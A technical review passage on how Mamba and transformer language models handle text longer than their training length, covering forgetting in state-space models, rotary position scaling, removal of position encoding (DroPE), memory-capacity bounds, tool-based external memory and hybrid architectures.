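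### Why forgetting more and forgetting less can both help

This is partly because the groups studied different models. When first-generation Mamba was made to forget faster, its perplexity on short text more than quadrupled, but the same change did little harm to Mamba-2. This fits the view that the older models forget too quickly and Mamba-2 too slowly. Mamba-2's state is also about eight times as large, so training puts less pressure on it to learn to forget.

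Chen and colleagues found that both approaches helped the same Mamba-2 model, so the difference between models can't be the whole answer. Besides their own methods, they tested one by Peiyuan Zhang that divides every step size by a constant, which makes the model forget less. This method also improved predictions on long text but worsened those on short text.

What the methods share is that they limit how much builds up in the state. A model can do that by forgetting faster or by writing less. The example head shows both, with a state that would normally be 1,852 at the end of a 2,048-token training sequence:

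| Change | State after 8,192 tokens | Weight of the oldest token relative to the newest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,592 | 44% |
| Retention × 0.9999, insertion × 0.75 | 3,022 | 19% |
| Sliding window of 2,048 tokens | 1,852 | 0% |
| A multiplied by 4 | 2,406 | 4% |
| Step size divided by 4 | 1,852 | 81% |
| Three tokens in four skipped | 1,852 | 81%, if the oldest token was kept |

Every change brings the state closer to the range the head was trained on, which should help if the unexplored states hypothesis is right. The choice of method hardly matters for length robustness, but it matters a great deal for length generalisation, because a sliding window removes the oldest token from the state entirely, while a smaller step size preserves most of that token's relative weight.

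A calibrated model may combine the two approaches. Lu and colleagues point out that some of MambaExtend's factors are above 1, so those layers forget faster while others forget more slowly. Their own calibration might do both within a single layer. Their graphs label the scaled quantity log(A), and multiplying log(A) by a number below 1 pulls every value of A towards 1. This would make slow-forgetting heads, with A below 1, forget faster and fast-forgetting heads, with A above 1, forget more slowly.

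A model may still fail to retrieve an old token whose weight has been preserved. Dividing the step size by 4 writes an important token at a quarter of its usual strength, among four times as many others. This may be why 24 step-size factors steadied the smallest model's predictions but didn't enable it to find passkeys. Skipping unimportant tokens keeps the important one at full strength, among no more tokens than in training, provided that the step sizes correctly indicate which tokens matter.

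## Short retraining of transformers for longer text

Similar work on transformers preceded the Mamba-2 result. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model learns to use information anywhere in a 128,000-token text mostly during pretraining, even if it pretrains on sequences of only 4,000 tokens. Other groups had treated this as a new ability that further training had to add, and Xiong and colleagues had trained on 400 billion more tokens to add it. Fu and colleagues expected a few billion to be enough.

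They continued training two Llama 2 models, using sequences of 80,000 tokens for the version with 7 billion weights and 64,000 for the one with 13 billion. The main test was a needle-in-a-haystack task, with a sentence hidden somewhere in a long essay. The training did not practise this task. The smaller model progressed as follows:

| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 to 300 million tokens | Loss on long text still falling |
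| 500 million to 1 billion | Fairly good retrieval up to 80,000 tokens, but not beyond |
| 5 billion | Good retrieval up to 80,000 tokens, extending to 128,000 |
| 10 billion | Retrieval beyond 80,000 tokens starting to get worse |

Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so 500 million tokens is 0.025% of pretraining and 5 billion is 0.25%. After retraining on 5 billion tokens, the smaller model scored 88.0 on the needle test, compared with 87.1 for GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models of the time.

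The small percentages are again weak evidence of a latent ability, because even 500 million tokens make 6,250 sequences of 80,000 tokens, each with many examples of how distant parts of a text relate. Most of the test was also within the new training length of 80,000 tokens, so only the range from 80,000 to 128,000 tested length generalisation. In that range, the model first improved and then got worse with more training, much as Mamba-2 models do in pretraining.

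The choice of documents also mattered. In the original mixture, about 30% of the data came from documents longer than 4,000 tokens, and Fu and colleagues raised this to about 70%. A model trained on the original mixture, also in 80,000-token sequences, reached nearly the same loss but did badly at retrieval. It is a little surprising that so many long documents were needed if the pretrained weights already supported retrieval at any distance. The models may have learned something about using distant text from these documents.

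Fu and colleagues attributed the need for any further training to how transformers encode position, and they adjusted that encoding. Later work has studied position encoding much more closely.

### Rotary position encoding

Attention compares tokens by content. The model computes a query vector q_i for the current token i and a key vector k_j for each token j up to that point. Their match is the score

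s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

where d_k is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The formula contains no positions, so the order of the earlier tokens makes no difference to it.

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, is the most widely used way of adding that information. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. Turning two arrows by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged, so only the distance between the tokens affects the score:

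s_ij = q_iᵀ R^(j−i) k_j / √d_k

R is the matrix that turns every pair by the amount for one token. Pair m turns by

ω_m = b^(−2(m−1)/d_k)

radians per token, where the base b is often 10,000. The first pair turns fastest, and each later pair turns more slowly.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses SmolLM-360M, a small open model, in its experiments. The model has 32 pairs in each attention head, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 2,048 tokens. The first pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens, but the last would need about 47,000, so it turns only 16 degrees over the whole training length.

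At a distance of 4,096 tokens, that pair reaches 31 degrees. It never reached this angle in training, so the model has not learned to match queries and keys there, and the scores may be much too high or too low. The fast pairs avoid this problem because they passed through every angle many times in training. In SmolLM-360M, 11 of the 32 pairs never complete a turn within the training length. A larger base slows the pairs down, so fewer of them complete a turn. With a base of 500,000 and a training length of 4,096, the split in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) puts half of the pairs in the slow group.

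### Rescaling the rotation

The simplest remedy, position interpolation, rotates the pairs more slowly on long texts. If the new text is s times the training length, the method divides every ω_m by s. With s = 2, a distance of 4,096 tokens produces the angles that 2,048 tokens used to produce, so every angle falls within the range seen in training. But neighbouring tokens also differ by only half the usual angle, which makes local word order harder to detect.

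YaRN, a popular refinement, slows only the pairs that need it. It multiplies ω_m by

γ_m = (1 − κ_m)/s + κ_m

where κ_m depends on r_m, the number of full turns the pair makes over the training length. If r_m is below 1, κ_m is 0 and the pair slows by the full factor s. If r_m is above 32, κ_m is 1 and the speed does not change. In between, κ_m = (r_m − 1)/31. (Gelberg and colleagues print ω_m where r_m belongs, but ω_m is never above 1, so a threshold of 32 would make no sense for it.)

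For SmolLM-360M at twice its training length, the numbers of turns are:

| Pair | Training, 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens, unscaled | Position interpolation | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 652 | 326 | 652 |
| 9 | 32.6 | 65.2 | 32.6 | 65.2 |
| 17 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

YaRN brings the slow pairs back into range and leaves the fast ones unchanged. A third method, NTK-aware scaling, also slows the later pairs most, but the factor changes smoothly from the first pair to the last.

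### Why YaRN acts like cropping

Without further training, YaRN keeps perplexity steady well past the training length. Gelberg and colleagues compared it with cropping, which deletes all but the most recent text that fits the training length. At up to twice that length, the two methods behaved almost identically. Perplexity stayed level with both, but the model could not retrieve a needle placed far from the question with either. YaRN therefore gave the model length robustness but not length generalisation.

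Their results for SmolLM-360M fit this description closely. In a test that averaged over needles at all depths, a model with perfect recall of its last 2,048 tokens and no access to earlier ones would score about 50% at twice the training length, 25% at four times and 12.5% at eight times. With YaRN, SmolLM scored 48.25%, 25.62% and 12.18%.

Gelberg and colleagues trace the problem to the slow pairs. Earlier work found that heads that attend by position, for example to the previous token, mainly use fast pairs, while heads that attend by content mainly use slow ones. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, YaRN barely changed the average attention of a positional head, but in a content head it moved a good deal of attention from some tokens near the needle to others.

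They argue that this failure is inevitable. If a slow pair keeps its speed, its angle leaves the trained range on long text. Slowing it enough to stay in range changes the scores that content heads rely on over long distances. But their argument doesn't show that either change must ruin retrieval. Further training may let the model adapt, as it did for Fu and colleagues.

It also applies only to models with slow pairs. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, used a base of 100 and rotated only 64 entries of each query and key in the layers that attend to the whole text. Their slowest pair completes a turn about every 544 tokens, so it passes through every angle several times within the training length of 4,096 tokens. They could extend the text to 262,144 tokens without rescaling the rotation.

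### Removing the position encoding

Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, pretrains a model with RoPE as usual and then removes this positional encoding from every layer. It then recalibrates the model with further training at the original length, so the model never trains on longer text.

A transformer can work without explicit positions because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if a head attends evenly to the first i tokens, the first token gets a weight of 1/i, and later layers can compute the position from that weight. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first attention layer can recover positions exactly.

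Models are trained with RoPE because they learn more slowly without it. At the start of training, all token vectors are small and similar, so without RoPE every head attends almost evenly to all tokens. Gelberg and colleagues prove that this evenness carries through all the layers, which leaves only a weak training signal for patterns such as "attend to the previous token". If the input is a single repeated token, the queries and keys get no signal at all without RoPE, whereas with RoPE the attention scores still vary with distance.

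*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found in experiments that training without position encoding was slower and sometimes produced sharp jumps in the loss, while rotating as little as 10% of the entries could work as well as rotating them all.

The timing of the removal matters for the same reason. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with 494 million weights for 16,000 steps and removed RoPE at different points. The final perplexity was 23.77 when the model was trained entirely without RoPE, 22.42 when RoPE was removed after 8,000 steps, and 21.73 when it was removed after 14,000 steps. The last result is almost the same as the 21.72 of a model that kept RoPE throughout.

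### Retrieval at twice the training length

The same model had a training length of 1,024 tokens. To test it at 2,048, Gelberg and colleagues hid four seven-digit numbers in essays, each with a key such as "elite-butterfly". The success rates over 500 trials were:

| Version | Numbers for several keys | Number for one key among several | All numbers for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unscaled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
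| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| No position encoding from the start | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

DroPE has its largest lead over YaRN on the middle task, multi-key retrieval, at 41.6% to 0.5%. But YaRN's score is oddly low, given that the same model scored 17.8% on retrieving several keys at once. NTK-aware scaling, at 19.4%, is probably a better comparison.

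These scores are also too low to establish length generalisation. The numbers were at random positions, so about half of them were in the last 1,024 tokens. A model that used only the second half of the text could still have scored close to 50% on the multi-key task.

The model trained without any position encoding did nearly as well as DroPE on two of the three tasks, so much of DroPE's advantage on longer text seems to come from the absence of the encoding. Pretraining with RoPE makes the model better overall, most clearly on the task with several keys.

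### SmolLM and Llama 2

The results for SmolLM-360M, which had already trained on 600 billion tokens, are stronger evidence. After recalibration, the model found 74.92% of needles at twice the training length, compared with 48.25% with YaRN. It found 55.00% at four times the training length and 52.20% at eight times.

Needles in the last 2,048 tokens can account for at most 50 percentage points of the score at twice the training length and 12.5 points at eight times. The model must therefore have found at least half of the more distant needles at twice the training length and at least 45% of them at eight times. So it did generalise to longer texts, at least for finding one conspicuous fact, without training on any text longer than 2,048 tokens.

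It did get a little help at test time. As a text gets longer, more tokens compete for attention, and the weight on any one of them shrinks. To counter this, Gelberg and colleagues multiplied SmolLM's attention scores by

β = 1 + 0.103 ln(s)

where s is again the length of the text relative to the training length. They chose the factor by minimising perplexity on held-out text of the target length.

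Suppose a needle's score is 9 points above that of every other token. With 2,048 other tokens, it gets about 80% of the attention, since e^9/(e^9 + 2,048) ≈ 0.80. With 16,384, it gets only 33%. At eight times the training length, β is 1.21, which raises the lead to 10.9 points and brings the share back to 77%. A model can't learn to retrieve from a change to one number, so the adjustment fits well with the ability being latent. However, as with MambaExtend's factors, the model's success depends on some calibration to longer text.

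The improvement on more realistic tasks is uneven. DroPE beat YaRN on all four tasks chosen from LongBench, for example by 29.33 to 20.78 on questions about a single document. Across all of LongBench, it led by only 13.81 to 13.07. On the single-document task, DroPE scored slightly lower than YaRN on texts of up to 4,000 tokens but led by 30.07 to 20.08 on texts of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, as expected if the benefit comes from using text from further back.

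Gelberg and colleagues also recalibrated Llama2-7B, using 20 billion tokens, and tested it on three LongBench tasks:

| Task | Original Llama2-7B | With NTK-aware scaling | With YaRN | With DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 17.26 | 21.81 | 23.13 | 25.90 |
| Questions across several | 10.43 | 10.91 | 7.65 | 12.88 |
| Summaries of reports | 32.41 | 32.91 | 26.65 | 39.47 |
| Average | 20.03 | 21.88 | 19.14 | 26.08 |

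DroPE did best on every task, while YaRN's average was below that of the unmodified model. The results don't include needle scores, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from distant text. The comparison also has no version of Llama2-7B that kept RoPE through the same 20 billion tokens, and SmolLM-360M lacks that control too. The model with 494 million weights has one. Its RoPE version trained on as many tokens as the DroPE version and, without rescaling, still found nothing at twice the training length.

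### How much training each method used

DroPE needs no long text, but it needs much more training than Mamba-2 did:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Further training | Share of pretraining | Sequence length in further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights (Fu and colleagues) | 2 trillion | 0.5 to 5 billion | 0.025% to 0.25% | 80,000 |
| DroPE, 494 million | 14 billion | 2 billion | 14% | 1,024 |
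| DroPE, SmolLM-360M | 600 billion | 30 to 120 billion | 5% to 20% | 2,048 |
| DroPE, SmolLM-1.7B | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 2% | 2,048 |
| DroPE, Llama2-7B | 2 trillion | 20 billion | 1% | 4,096 |

Gelberg and colleagues put the retraining of Llama2-7B at 0.5% of its pretraining tokens because they assume it was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, twice Meta's figure. Even 0.5% would be several times the largest share that Mamba-2 needed, and the 20 billion tokens of retraining are 80 times as many as in Mamba-2's 500-step run.

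Most of this training may go towards repairing the damage from removing RoPE. SmolLM-360M regained over 95% of its performance on ordinary short tasks within 5 billion tokens, or 0.8% of its pretraining, and the rest of the training brought it level with the original or slightly above. At the highest learning rate, training became unstable and ended with a loss of 6.33. Normalising the queries and keys reduced this to 2.50. At lower learning rates, the model recovered without this normalisation.

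Knowing when long-text retrieval appears during recalibration would help explain how the model does it. If retrieval appears as performance on short tasks recovers, the model has probably applied its existing way of finding information over a longer range, but it may have learned a new way if retrieval appears much later. Training only at the original length can't reward the use of more distant tokens, which favours the first explanation, but a model can still learn a lot from 20 billion tokens.

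### Long-context training in current models

Developers of large models still train on long text. They do most of the pretraining on short sequences, because attention takes a lot of compute on long ones, and add a long-context stage near the end. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, give 4,000 to 8,000 tokens as the usual pretraining range. They train their own Ring-linear models on sequences that lengthen in stages from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. These models are hybrids, and the larger one, with 104 billion weights, has one attention layer after every seven recurrent layers that use linear attention.

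The Allen Institute for AI combined such a stage with DroPE. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built a model with 7 billion weights in which three layers out of four use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses attention. After up to 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and a further intermediate stage, they trained it on 100 billion tokens for longer contexts, once with YaRN and once without any position encoding. The scores on RULER were:

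| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, a transformer, with YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

YaRN was slightly ahead up to 16,000 tokens, but DroPE led by 8 points at 64,000. Merrill and colleagues chose DroPE for the released model, and suggest that it suits hybrids because the recurrent layers already keep track of word order. The result is good evidence that removing RoPE helps on long text. It is weaker evidence of what a model can do without long-context training, since both versions received 100 billion tokens of such training.

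*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes how a group in Bengaluru also used DroPE while growing the LightningLM family from a small model to one with about 120 billion weights, on a single machine with eight processors. The group removed the main rotary encoding when the model had 9 billion weights, before expanding it to 120 billion. The loss rose by about 0.12 (a 13% higher perplexity) but soon recovered at the original training length of about 8,000 tokens.

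Shravan placed the removal before the last phase of that stage, when the learning rate becomes very low, because a model adapts slowly once its updates are small. LightningLM is also a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and sparse attention, so the quick recovery may be partly due to its recurrent layers. Shravan mentions a possible reach of 64,000 tokens or more, but extrapolates this from the results of Gelberg and colleagues. Shravan's group did not test LightningLM on texts longer than its training length.

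### What exists before long-context training

Tokui and colleagues came closest to directly testing the claim Fu and colleagues made in 2024. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, and then trained them on 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144 tokens. The models differed in how they divided the same attention budget, from many narrow heads to a few wide ones.

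Before the long training, Tokui and colleagues looked for retrieval heads, the attention heads that pick out the planted item in a needle test. They changed no weights but sharpened the models' attention at test time, much as DroPE does. Averaged over three runs, the number of retrieval heads was:

| Width of each head | Before long training | After | Present both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
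| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

Nearly all the retrieval heads that existed before training on long text remained afterwards, and in the models with wider heads, this training added few new ones. This supports Fu and colleagues' view that models mostly learn to retrieve during pretraining on short text.

Tokui and colleagues then repeated the long training with the attention projections frozen. These are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values and combine the results. The other 83.4% of the weights could still change. The table compares average RULER scores, over lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens, with those of the pretrained models under sharpened attention:

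| Width of each head | Gain with projections frozen | Extra gain from training them too |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.01 points | 2.19 points |
| 256 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
| 512 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

With the widest heads, the model could achieve most of the improvement by changing the inputs to the matrices that do the matching, without changing the matrices themselves. With the narrowest heads, the pretrained model scored 29 with sharpened attention alone, and 8 billion tokens of long training added only about 2 points to that. Much of these models' ability on long text was therefore already available after pretraining, although the average score includes texts no longer than those in pretraining.

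The differences between head widths are less certain than they look in the table, because the final scores varied by 4 to 8 points between runs. The freezing experiment also left most of the network trainable, so it can't rule out that those parts learned the ability during retraining. The retrieval heads are better evidence for a latent ability, because Tokui and colleagues found them without further training.

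### The difference from Mamba

A transformer that fails on long text still has a representation of every token in memory. The rotary encoding distorts comparisons between distant tokens, but a developer can remove it and leave the memory intact. Once the model has adapted, it can use its ordinary method of matching queries to keys on tokens further back in the text. Removing the rotary encoding can therefore produce length generalisation as well as length robustness.

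Mamba has no such part to remove. It fails on long text because of its state, which is its only memory of earlier tokens. Post-training by state passing has to change how the model writes to that memory and what it forgets. The model cannot recover an early fact that has faded from the state, however well it reads what remains.

DroPE disrupts a transformer's processing of short text and then has to restore it, while Mamba-2 starts its post-training with its short-text performance intact. The much larger number of training tokens in DroPE is therefore not evidence that the transformer had less latent ability to handle long text.

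## What a fixed-size state cannot hold

Post-training can change what a Mamba model keeps in its state, but not the size of the state. If a task requires more memory than the state can hold, no set of weights will solve it, so there is no latent ability to elicit and further training can't add one. But many of Mamba's memory failures happen long before the state could be full, so the state's size doesn't explain them.

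### The counting bound

A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values. After the model processes a text, its output depends only on the state's value. If two different texts leave the model in the same state, it produces the same output for both, so if the task is to repeat the text, at least one output is wrong.

Suppose the state has 3 bits and every text is a string of the letters *a* and *b*. The state can take only eight values, so the model can copy at most eight strings of any given length:

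| Length of string | Possible strings | Largest share the model can copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.8% |

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general version. If a text consists of L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of D, then

error ≥ 1 − 2^b / D^L

The model therefore fails more than half the time if b is less than L log2(D) − 1. This threshold does not depend on the number of weights or the training method. Extra layers help only by adding state. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that a stack of state-space layers can do no more than a single layer whose state has as many bits as all of theirs combined.

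The bound does not apply to a transformer, because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by finding where the last n tokens occurred in the original and writing the token that came next. This can fail only if the same n tokens occur twice, and in 1,000 random letters the chance of any repeated five-letter sequence is about 4%. But on long texts, a transformer needs more memory than a model with a fixed-size state. In *Fixed State, Long Reach*, the attention model needed 82 gigabytes at 256,000 tokens, and the Mamba-2 model needed 7.5.

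The bound is very loose for real models. The 370-million-weight Mamba-2 model has a state of 12.9 million values, or about 206 million bits at 16 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the bound rules out reliable copying only beyond about 13 million tokens. The usable capacity is surely much smaller, because items in the state interfere with one another. Still, the bound can't explain why the public model fails at 16,000 tokens.

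### Failures well below the limit

Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million weights to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with a specially designed position encoding was nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

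A thousand random letters carry only 4,700 bits, and this Mamba's state held at least 786,000 numbers. The state was more than large enough for the letters, but the model had not learned a method that works on longer strings. Better training could therefore help, as state passing did to some extent in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's copying test.

There is a similar gap between publicly released models. Jelassi and colleagues compared first-generation Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers pretrained on the same text. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million weights, copied ordinary text much better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models are generally slightly better at predicting text. When the words were in random order, the largest Mamba failed to copy any 300-token string correctly. The smallest Pythia model was also better at looking up a number in a phone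 book of 70 or more entries.

Jelassi and colleagues attribute these failures to the fixed-size state, since random word order makes text harder to compress. But they also acknowledge that the large models' states have enough bits for the text, and even 300 completely random tokens carry fewer than 5,000 bits. The counting bound therefore does not rule out copying at these lengths, though copying may be hard for Mamba to learn.

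Another experiment varied how much the model had to remember. The model had to find a short sequence in a longer string and write what followed it. When the sequence was given after the string, the model had to store the whole string in case any part of it was needed, and Mamba did badly beyond its training length of 30 tokens. When the sequence was given first, the model could ignore everything that didn't match, and Mamba generalised perfectly to longer strings.

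Large pretrained models do not manage this so easily. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave an 8-billion-weight Mamba-2 model a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew, even though a ten-digit number takes about 33 bits to store and the model's state has 58.7 million values. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books.

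Yarden and colleagues then left that word out and changed only the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number. When they multiplied these step sizes by a large enough constant, the model wrote the digits more strongly into its state and retrieval became almost perfect. Reducing the step sizes brought accuracy close to zero. The model's existing weights were evidently enough to store, retain and read out the number.

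The model struggled to recognise the right entry soon enough. A simple classifier could tell from a token's representation whether it belonged to the right entry, but the classifier's accuracy levelled off only after nearly 10 of the 56 layers. The step sizes did not reflect which entry was right until several layers later, after some of the layers most important for retrieval had already updated their states.

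This is good evidence of a latent ability to retain and retrieve a number, but not to do the whole task, because the experimenters told the model which digits mattered. Yarden and colleagues suggest that the problem could come from the training or from the design, which computes each step size from a single token's representation. Jelassi and colleagues trained small Mamba models on a similar task, and their results suggest that training can overcome the problem, at least in a simpler setting.

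### What passkey retrieval measures

In passkey retrieval, the amount to remember stays the same as the text grows. A state that has stored the key could keep it, so the counting bound doesn't limit the length of the text. Chen and colleagues' version of the test is easier still because it gives the key twice.

Models that have trained only on ordinary text do have a limit in practice, because they don't know to ignore the filler. Chen and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes at various training lengths and recorded the longest text on which each size retrieved the key more than 95% of the time. They fitted this curve:

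T_recall = 4.756 (1.365^N_S − 1) − 0.742

As in their formula for the forgetting threshold, N_S is the number of values in the state, in millions, and T_recall appears to be in thousands of tokens. The formula gives:

| Weights in the model | Values in the state | Longest text with accurate recall |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 0.8 million | 600 tokens |
| 47 million | 1.6 million | 2,300 |
| 85 million | 2.4 million | 4,500 |
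| 130 million | 4.8 million | 15,700 |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | 258,000 |
| 780 million | 19.3 million | 1.9 million |

For large states, the text-length limit grows by about 36% with each additional million values. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible states, which grows exponentially with the number of values while the information to store stays constant. That explains why capacity is not a problem, but not why the limit should grow exponentially, since the 17 bits to be stored fit easily into even the smallest of these states. The law is therefore better read as a description of how these particular models behaved.

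It also depends heavily on the 370-million-weight model. The tests stopped at 256,000 tokens, so that model's real limit could be higher, and the figure for the 780-million-weight model is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues also used passkey scores to choose which learning rates and saved copies to report, so the results show the models at their best. They noticed that copies with very similar losses could differ a lot in retrieval, which is another reason not to infer recall from perplexity.

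A good passkey score therefore does not show that a model can remember many facts, or a detail that seemed unimportant until someone asked about it. If a text gave a five-digit number for each of 1,000 people, a model that had to recall any of them would need about 16,600 bits of state for the numbers alone, and twice as many for a list twice as long. The 370-million-weight model of Chen and colleagues, which found nearly every passkey at 256,000 tokens, might still be unable to copy a page of text.

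### Tools as external memory

A model can also keep information outside its state. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, studies state-space models that read and write an external memory. It begins with a limit on long outputs. A task counts as "long-form generation" if the number of different answers needed to cover a share α of cases grows without bound as the problems get harder. Adding two n-digit numbers qualifies because the number of possible sums grows about tenfold with each extra digit.

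They prove that, beyond some level of difficulty, any model with a fixed-size state gets at least a fraction 1 − α of the problems wrong. The proof is another counting argument. Just before the model starts its answer, everything it has kept from its input is in the state, so with 2^b possible states it can get at most 2^b different answers right. Writing out its reasoning first or making a single tool call does not help, because the information still has to pass through the state. The argument works for any α above zero, so the error approaches 100% as the numbers get longer.

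The result changes if the model can return to the external memory any number of times, including while it writes the answer. In long addition, each step needs only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations, however long the numbers are. The model can learn all 200 from five-digit sums. It then has to repeat the same step for each column, while the memory holds the numbers.

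Malach and colleagues prove a general version by using the external memory as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Any task a computer can solve then reduces to a finite table of rules, and a learner can find nearly all the rules that matter from suitable training data. However, the proof assumes that the learner works by matching strings, not by the usual training of a neural network, and that the training data spells out every step of the algorithm.

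In the experiments, ordinary training worked too. Mamba learned from sums of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Without tools, or with a single tool call, it generalised little or not at all. On other tasks, the results at the largest size where a model scored above 5% were:

| Task | Largest size in training | Mamba | Pythia, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 79% at 20 digits |
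| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 12% at 14 digits |
| Evaluating a network of logical operations | 10 nodes | 98% at 1,000 nodes | 5% at 1,000 nodes |
| Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks | 8 disks | 49% at 12 disks | 100% at 8 disks |

A 1,000-digit sum contains only about 3,300 bits, so the failures without tools don't confirm the theorem. The 370-million-weight Mamba-2 model would reach the theoretical limit only with numbers of about 62 million digits, by the same calculation as for copying. The models without tools probably failed to learn a method that works at every length, as in the copying experiments.

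In the last experiment, Malach and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Mamba and Pythia models, each with 1.4 billion weights, on about 100,000 examples of a coding agent fixing a bug in a program of up to 16 files. Pythia, a transformer, did better than Mamba on small programs when the examples came from a capable coding model. On programs larger than any in training, Mamba did better if it had learned to run the code, edit a few files and run it again. Mamba failed on large programs when it had learned to print every file and then make all the changes at once.

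The external memory is an added resource, since neither the weights nor the state contains the stored digits or files. The arithmetic models also started from random weights and trained on worked solutions, so they learned the procedure from that training. They do show that Mamba can apply a rule consistently over sequences far longer than those in training, which is a form of length robustness. The tool removes much of the need for full length generalisation, because it brings distant information back to the end of the text whenever the model needs it.

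Some ability to use tools may already be latent in pretrained models. Malach and colleagues report that Codestral Mamba, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and no built-in tool calling, used tools about as well as several transformers that have tool calling built in. A claim about such a model's accessible support has to specify the tools as well as the number of attempts.

### Adding attention layers

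A hybrid model's memory grows with the text because its attention layers store every token. A few attention layers can be enough. Qwen3.5 has one for every three recurrent layers, and the Granite 4.0 models in recent experiments have four out of 40.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, erased either the recurrent state or the attention layers' memory, and then asked a question. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at recalling exact items. With only the recurrent state, their accuracy was zero, even on short lists that would easily fit in the state.

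The recurrent state did carry other information. When the text included an instruction to answer only in French, the model usually followed it with the recurrent state alone but almost never with the attention memory alone. Erasing one memory creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, so Afendulev and colleagues also paired the attention memory from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and the language came from the second.

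*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that recurrent layers also help with recall indirectly, by preparing the query that an attention layer uses to look up an item. In Qwen3.5-9B, replacing the output of one group of recurrent layers with the output it produced for a different question made the model answer that other question 97% to 99% of the time. The test used only eight pairs of words, so it shows how the lookup works but doesn't measure how much the model can remember. In their theoretical work, Cooper and colleagues divide the task in a similar way to construct small hybrids that can copy selected items and recall associated pairs with a working memory that grows more slowly than the text.

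The zero score for recurrent memory in hybrids is weak evidence about pure Mamba models, which can recall some items without attention. Training does little to push a hybrid to store exact items in its recurrent state if its attention layers already store them. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that long-range recall in hybrids depends disproportionately on the attention layers, and that fine-tuning a hybrid on written-out reasoning can break this recall.
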